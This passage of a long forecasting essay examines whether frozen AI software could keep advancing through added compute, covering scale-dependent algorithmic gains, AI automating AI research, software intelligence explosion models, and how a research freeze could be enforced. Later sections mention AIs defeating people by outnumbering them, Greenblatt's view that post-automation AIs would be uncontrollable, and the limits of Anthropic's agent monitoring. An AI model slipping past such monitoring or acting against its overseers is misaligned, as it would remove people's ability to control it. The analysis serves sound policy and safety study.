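| First | 2025 | 21,400-fold | 91% |
| Current | 2023 | 3,360-fold | 88% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. In the current version, the transformer provides a factor of 352, the Chinchilla advice a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Better data and tokenizers, which the experiments did not cover, could explain much of the difference.

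The totals are far less certain than the experiments. At the team's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 estimate is for a run of about 10^22 FLOP, so it extends the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. The growth rate in the first version implies that the gain rises roughly as training compute to the power of 0.34, which means a 50-fold increase over five orders of magnitude. An exponent of 0.25 would mean an 18-fold increase and 0.45 about a 180-fold increase, and these exponents are hard to distinguish with experiments on such small models. The revision alone halved the total for 2023.

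A better-tuned LSTM could also shrink the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little on scaling LSTMs. In one small LSTM, just turning off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that someone might find settings that change the slope.

When extended over shorter distances, the extrapolation agrees fairly well with other work. It gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage on the computers of 2017, while Ho and colleagues estimated 60-fold. So the advantage probably grew with scale, but it is much less certain that it reached the hundreds.

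### Converting between years

Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same modern transformer at a larger size each year. The first version of the paper calculates that software would seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an older transformer. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* concludes that apparent algorithmic progress may come from larger computers.

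The same thing would happen under a software freeze. If the methods of December 2026 improve more steeply with scale than older methods, each larger model will seem to have better software than the last, even though only its size has changed. A forecaster who models a freeze by subtracting the whole yearly software gain would then subtract too much.

Scale-dependence also makes it harder to convert old compute requirements into new ones. If software gains are sixfold a year, a task that required 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods requires about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with today's, but only if the gain is the same for runs of every size. If the gain instead keeps growing with training compute C as C^0.25 beyond today's 10^26 FLOP, the requirement falls to 3 × 10^29, and if it shrinks as C^(−0.1), the requirement rises to 6 × 10^30. Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10^29 would likely be feasible by 2030, so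 a modest change in this exponent could determine whether hardware alone would be enough within a few years.

Gundlach's results are little help in choosing that exponent, because developers already used transformers in 2020 and only the Chinchilla advice came later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* recalculates the first version's figures as if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain between 2017 and 2025 then falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the transformer. (Another passage in the first version puts the gain at this scale at about 20-fold.) A yearly rate measured over a period that includes the transformer's arrival may therefore be too high for the years since.

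The evidence on other changes since 2020 is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies, one with a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other with a twentyfold gain at 10^20. In both studies the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning probably works better at scale too, but nobody has published a measurement of how its gain changes with training compute.

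Data selection may have the opposite effect. Forethought cites a paper arguing that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. If so, much of the twelvefold data gain that Patel and Han measured in small models would disappear in large ones. Nobody knows whether these opposite effects cancel out, so both the sign and the size of the exponent are uncertain.

Bigger computers would also make a software freeze harder to maintain. Researchers can easily miss an idea whose advantage grows with scale, because it barely beats a well-tuned older method in a small experiment, but the difference is obvious at a larger scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, so it could not have stayed undiscovered for long. This counts against plans such as AI 2040, which would raise the largest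 training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

### Can we sort ideas by the scale they need?

If some ideas work equally well at every scale, researchers can keep making progress without larger computers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for the mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent group included layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, and rotary encoding, which represents word order, with estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each.

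They then tested some of the changes on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives the compute-efficiency gain, where a figure below 1 means the change reduced efficiency.

| Change | Class | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips most earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
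| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and faster attention code together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows fit the theory, but in the others the supposedly independent gains fell sharply when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes and short training runs, the drop could be noise, but the results are still poor evidence that those gains stay constant. The figures for sparse attention also conflict, because the larger model reached a lower loss with it than without it, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain above 1.

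The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to classify any particular idea. Evidence for the broader pattern, that the largest past gains came from changes that suit large computers, comes mainly from the transformer and designs derived from it.

### What the ideas cost to find

Compute can also drive software progress by letting researchers run experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett (2025; not the Matthew Barnett behind the direct approach), lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the total compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

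Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a model to confirm that they worked. Some still needed many chips for a short test. Among the other 27, the compute used for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP.

Peter Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of these innovations if they had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. They might have managed more by designing experiments that needed less compute. But the estimates leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests at full scale, all of which such limits would have affected. The list of innovations also excludes the leading companies' private methods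 and everything in post-training.

This is compatible with Gundlach's result, because finding an idea and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. If compute had been capped at the level of GPT-2, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they would have missed most of its eventual advantage over the LSTM. In a software freeze, developers already have the idea and can keep using it in larger models.

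The harder cases are ideas that look useless until someone tests them at scale. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that these ideas produce the largest gains, so the laboratories with the most compute are best placed to find them. Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few groups could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, replied that an experiment on hundreds of H100s counts as small only at a leading laboratory. That reply seems fair, and it suggests that discovery needs substantial compute, but not necessarily a full-sized training run for every idea.

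### What happens to task length if compute slows down?

Whitfill and colleagues made the most explicit model of compute as the deeper driver. Their measure of ability is METR's time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They assume that

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly growth of A = (λ/β) × yearly growth of E

where growth means the change in the logarithm. C is training compute, E is the compute for experiments, and A is the compute-efficiency gain from software. F can be any smooth function. λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

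If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. On this account, laboratories need compute to make software progress, and they progress more slowly when they have less of it.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to those projections and estimated that the slowdown would delay an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, they estimated a delay of seven years.

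The result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to software progress. In the main model, more or better researchers make no difference, and neither does AI that does research. The result also holds if research labour grows at the same rate as compute. But the causal claim is hard to test against history, because compute, staff and ability all grew quickly over the same years.

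Their experiment tested a narrower claim, that the time horizon grows as a power of training compute when the software stays fixed. They compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use one set of methods. The points lay close to parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. Much of the flattening disappeared after they corrected for the larger models having too little training text for their size. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and covered only two model families.

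That part of the model applies directly to a software freeze. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software progress was worth a factor of 3.5 a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would then account for

ln(4.5) / (ln(4.5) + ln(3.5)) ≈ 55%

of the growth in time horizons. Freezing the software would stretch the doubling time from seven months to nearly thirteen. Compute may well have paid for the other 45% too, but during a freeze laboratories could not spend it on finding better methods. Even if compute was the deeper cause of past progress, it doesn't follow that compute alone could continue it.

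### Design changes that make larger runs possible

Bigger computers would also have been much less useful without better designs. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold figure for model changes leaves this out, because experiments at one small scale can't show the value of a change that lets a large run finish.

The residual stream is a good example. Older networks passed a signal through each layer in turn, so every layer multiplied it. Over a hundred layers, shrinking the signal by 10% per layer leaves less than 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% per layer multiplies it by almost 14,000. In both cases the training code gets little usable information about how to adjust the early layers. The residual stream made much deeper networks trainable by having each layer add its output to a running total instead.

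It only postpones the problem, as *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* explains. The layers' contributions tend to point in similar directions, so the running total keeps growing. Weight decay prevents later layers from growing enough to keep up, so they have less and less effect. Proposed fixes are recent, and developers often avoid great depth instead. Llama 3's largest model had 126 layers, while *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives 61 for the newer DeepSeek-V4 and 93 for Kimi K3.

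Other limits come from memory. For each new token, an attention layer must read stored data about all the earlier ones, and chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch that data. Multi-query attention and other designs that store less of it helped raise the usable length of text from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. In the original experiments, multi-query attention made generating text about 12 times as fast but saved almost nothing in training, so a measure based only on training compute would not count this gain. The mixture of experts removed a different limit by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. The largest models that use all their parameters for every token have hundreds of billions, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

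These limits usually appear gradually, as small inefficiencies that get worse with size, but some faults are more sudden. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes programming errors that leak a little information about the text a model is supposed to predict. A small model can't use the leak and trains normally, while a large one learns to use it and then collapses. A freeze could reasonably allow engineers to fix such an error, but not to redesign the residual stream.

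How soon a frozen design would fail depends on how far developers try to scale it. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a model with about 45 times as many parameters as one of 10^26. With Microsoft AI's proportions, a 78-layer model would grow to roughly 280 layers. The deeper model might need some repairs, though developers could make it wider instead. A trillionfold increase in compute would mean 7,800 layers, and a design that engineers had tested only at today's sizes would be unlikely to work at that scale without changes.

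Scaling laws describe training runs in which nothing goes wrong, so they can't be used to predict whether frozen software would keep working in larger runs. It might fail, and a strict software freeze would then stop progress well before the irreducible loss or the supply of chips became the limit.

### Dividing the credit

Because hardware and software each make the other more valuable, software's share of progress depends on how we divide the credit. In rounded figures from Gundlach and colleagues, better methods give an 8-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,300-fold gain at 10^22. Moving from an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP to a modern transformer at 10^22 is therefore equivalent to multiplying the LSTM's compute by 1.3 × 10^10. We can credit either the hardware change or the software change first.

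| Order of the two changes | Credit to software | Credit to compute | Software's share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods first, then more compute | 8 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 9% |
| More compute first, then better methods | 1,300 | 10^7 | 31% |

Both rows are correct. They differ by a factor of about 160 only because both changes happened. A percentage has a clear meaning only if we state the older method, the size of the run and the order of the changes.

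The choice of arithmetic can matter just as much. Josephson says compute-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of past software gains, while Gundlach and colleagues put the share from their two changes at 88%. If we multiply the training gains within each group that Sanderson and colleagues list, then compare the logarithms of the products, the compute-dependent share is 86% to 89%. The apparent disagreement may therefore come mostly from comparing the factors themselves instead of their logarithms.

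To predict the effect of a software freeze, we need to know how quickly dangerous abilities grow when a laboratory enlarges its December 2026 recipe and changes nothing else. We don't need to divide the credit for past gains between software and larger computers. A laboratory could measure the early part of this growth by training a series of models at increasing scale with the complete recipe, including reinforcement learning, and testing each one.

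## Would a scaled-up system end the freeze by improving the software itself?

A scaled-up system probably would end the freeze, perhaps long before it could cause extinction. AI research is mostly work that people do at computers. If a laboratory kept making its models more capable by adding hardware, it would eventually have models that could do this work too. Unless someone stopped them, they would find better methods, and the software would improve again.

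Even if a scaled-up system could improve its own software, that would not settle what frozen software could do at a large enough scale, because the thought experiment can stipulate that no human or machine changes it. But in a world with ever more hardware, the freeze would probably end before hardware reached that scale. A forecaster would want to know how much compute today's software needs to produce a good AI researcher, which may be far less than it needs to produce an extinction-level AI. "No new ideas" is also ambiguous, because it could rule out new ideas from people only, or also from the AIs that enough hardware produces.

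### Does the ability to do research come first?

The argument fails if a model could become able to cause extinction before it could do useful AI research. That order seems unlikely for AIs acting against people. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat people by outnumbering them assumes AIs that can do any job a person can do remotely, which includes AI research. It is also unusually easy to train AIs for this job, because the experiments run on computers, many give a result within hours, and a lower loss or a higher test score shows whether an idea worked.

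Models have already mastered some of the routine parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

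Models are worse at choosing between whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

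But a model doesn't need that kind of judgement to end a software freeze. Finding a better filter for training text or a better rule for setting the learning rate would be enough, and both can be tested automatically. Poor judgement would make the resulting progress slower and narrower.

For misuse, the order is less certain. A model might give someone decisive help with a pathogen without being any good at machine learning. So far, the two kinds of ability have appeared at about the same time. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Both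 thresholds are well below the level of ability that could cause extinction.

### How much of the research AI already does

If the freeze began in December 2026, AI would already be doing much of the work of AI research and development. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to track this share and estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Nothing reached AL5, but Claude was at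 least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

Claude models did the grading, which is a reason for caution. The share of work is also a poor measure of speed on its own. If the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest.

METR tried to measure the speed of improvement directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the company's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

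Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning around then.

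These estimates are hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where models improve fastest.

### What TasteVal measured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can run a research project better than people, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing training data or pretraining a small language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same job with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each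 problem, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same result with less than half the experimental compute. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

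The quality of the final result has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without a similar speed-up. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching the result an expert would reach, but their final results have not improved nearly as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and gave each one to the model ready-made, which leaves out the judgement that TASTE is meant to test.

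The experiments were also small. An H100 can perform at most about 3 × 10^20 operations in 40 hours, some 350,000 times fewer than a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An idea that helps mainly in large runs, as the transformer did, could look useless at this scale. An AI researcher that excels in TasteVal might therefore miss the most valuable ideas, although growing hardware would let it run ever larger experiments.

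### When better software speeds up its own improvement

If AIs do the research, a gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and they can then find further gains. Against this, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought's researchers compare the two effects with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

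Suppose the hardware is fixed and research input is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So

time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates on fixed hardware. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months, roughly the pace implied by a sixfold to tenfold gain each year.

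| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 340 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years and 1 month |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months |

Small differences in r around 1 therefore matter a lot, but most estimates are too uncertain to detect them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a model of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, so r is probably above 1, and that the first AIs able to automate all of the research could produce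 far better ones within months.

The answer depends on what counts as research input. Eth and Davidson count people, but labs have also been buying much more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues treat that compute as the only input. If software improves 3.5-fold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, r would be ln(3.5)/ln(4.5), or 0.83.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical still. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest. He wrote this in September, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But METR's estimate shows a faster pace, not continuing acceleration, so both can be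 right.

Ending the freeze doesn't require an explosion. In the thought experiment the hardware keeps growing, and more hardware means more AI researchers and more experiments even if the software stands still. If research input grows with both, and r is below 1, software settles into steady growth:

growth of software = r × (growth of software + growth of hardware)

growth of software = r/(1 − r) × growth of hardware

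If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and r is 0.5, software also improves 2.5-fold a year. If Naam's estimate means r is between 0.1 and 0.2, software would improve by 11% to 26% a year. The lower figures are small enough that a forecaster could treat the software as nearly frozen. If r is 0.8, the formula gives an improvement of nearly 40-fold a year, which would make the freeze irrelevant almost at once.

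### What could slow the loop down

Eth and Davidson discuss two main bottlenecks. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and each new model can take months to train. They think software gains would ease both limits, since better methods reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs. A tenfold gain would let a laboratory retrain a model of the same quality in nine days instead of three months. But any part of the gain used to make the model more capable can't also be used to shorten training.

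People judge the first bottleneck very differently, which shows in their estimates of how much progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold, or about eightfold under the AI Futures Project's model. If the same relationship held at every speed, researchers who worked 100 times faster would make progress about 7 times as fast on Redwood's figure, 5 times on the AI Futures Project's and 2.4 times on Anthropic's.

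Better judgement eases this bottleneck in a way that faster work doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that doubling a researcher's efficiency with experiments brings the same benefit as doubling the speed of the hardware. When they substituted their results into the AI Futures Project's model and assumed the recent trend would continue, the probability that improving judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it extends a trend observed over about a year on eight small problems to all of AI research.

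Scale-dependent innovations, which save more compute in larger training runs, make past software progress look faster than it would be on fixed hardware. In Davidson's example, which uses invented figures, mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in runs of 10^25 FLOP. If laboratories discovered it when runs were small and then scaled up, an analyst would credit software with the factor of 4, although AIs working on fixed hardware would get only the factor of 1.1.

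Davidson thinks the real error is much smaller, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow in between. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5.

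Davidson concludes that the correction probably isn't a significant drag. But in his example, where the two models are a year apart, it lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about 24% (ln(2.5)/ln(3.3) ≈ 0.76). An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, below the threshold of 1. The figures are invented, and more frequent measurement would make the correction smaller, but even a small correction could matter when estimates of r are this close to 1. Davidson wants companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

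The correction applies when hardware is fixed. If the number of chips keeps growing, AI researchers also benefit from scale, and the uncorrected figure is more accurate. More hardware therefore makes a renewed burst of software progress both more likely and larger.

Other possible limits are a shortage of data and a gap between what works in the laboratory and what works in the world. Tom Davidson and James Tillman discuss both in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), and Davidson expects neither to stop the process. The gap would matter more for extinction than for AI research, because an AI could become very good at lowering losses and passing tests and still fail at plans that depend on people and machinery it can't simulate.

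### A millionfold gain from software or from chips

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a median guess that software would add six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates research at one company. He starts from 20,000 AI copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working at 50 times human speed. He gets the factor of 50 by multiplying the gains from longer hours (3), faster thinking (5), better coordination (2) and flexible use of cheaper models (2), then rounding down from 60.

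The second row of the table then follows from his rule of thumb that each tenfold gain triples the number of copies and makes them 1.25 times as fast. The last two rows show the same starting point with a million times more chips.

| Case | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Quality of each copy | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research first fully automated | 20,000 | 50 | about the tenth-best human | 1 million |
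| A millionfold software gain, same chips | 20 million | 200 | far above any human | 4 billion |
| A million times more chips, frozen weights | 20 billion | 50 | unchanged | 1 trillion |
| A million times more chips, frozen recipe | 20 million | 50 at most | much better | up to 1 billion |

In the last row the model is 1,000 times larger, so the extra chips run only 1,000 times as many copies. The result is broadly similar to the software row, as expected, because effective compute is defined as the extra hardware that would give the same performance. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a millionfold increase in chips would take 15 years and require matching increases in factories, electricity and training text. The software gain would take a year in Greenblatt's median case, and the data centres would look the same from outside.

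With frozen weights, more hardware provides far more AI workers than better software would, but none of them is more capable. That would be enough for work that can be divided into many checkable parts. Greenblatt thinks the best AI researchers achieve much more than ordinary ones with the same computers, so the quality of the workers should matter a lot in AI research.

Six orders of magnitude is his guess about a process nobody has seen. He also thinks the resulting AIs would probably be uncontrollable with anything like current methods. In a world that made little effort to control them but guarded well against human thieves, he gives a 10% to 20% chance of avoiding a severe security failure. An uncontrollable system could therefore appear soon after the freeze ended, even if hardware alone would have needed decades.

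### What would hold the software still?

Companies have strong reasons not to stop. According to a post quoted with Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI described AI that can do AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But Anthropic also describes a future in which AIs improve themselves and only compute limits the pace.

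Rules about hardware or model size would not be enough to freeze software. In 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The compute limit would need the research restriction to stay effective, because if software became ten times more efficient each year, the largest permitted run would match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs within two years.

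Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a similar view in December 2026, when they examined Pachocki's proposal to cap pretraining loss. Companies under such a cap would still have reason to look for better methods, and the unused advances would accumulate. Someone could leak or steal them. A company could also use them to catch up very quickly if the cap ended or if it broke the cap. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it would have an unused 36-fold improvement.

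Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the cap. They argue that a backlog of unused advances makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and governments might lift the limits gradually or never. They would much prefer a version that also limited research into pretraining methods, and have published a proposal for one. Almost every way of slowing AI builds up some means of faster progress later. A software freeze would build up hardware, since five years of 2.5-fold annual growth would leave about 100 times more computing power available when the first new idea arrived.

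Enforcing limits on research looks harder than enforcing limits on chips. Peter Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of 36 important innovations with no more than eight H100s, so an inspector who counted large clusters would miss much of the work. Rules would also have to separate forbidden research from permitted maintenance, which is difficult because a change that keeps a large training run from failing may also make it more efficient.

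Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read a company's training code and data, and run extra training to look for abilities the company has hidden. These auditors would see what competitors most want to know. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders currently depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. CSET thinks an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

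The people enforcing a freeze would have to watch the AIs as well. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review around 50. These systems look for dangerous actions, which are often easier to recognise than a forbidden improvement to a training method made during ordinary programming.

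A ban would also have large drawbacks. Users would lose most of the yearly fall in prices. A broad ban would cover a good deal of university research and some safety work, because methods for understanding or correcting a model can also make it more capable. A narrow ban on pretraining research would have smaller drawbacks, but reinforcement learning could still improve, which is the same gap Larsen and colleagues see in a cap on loss.
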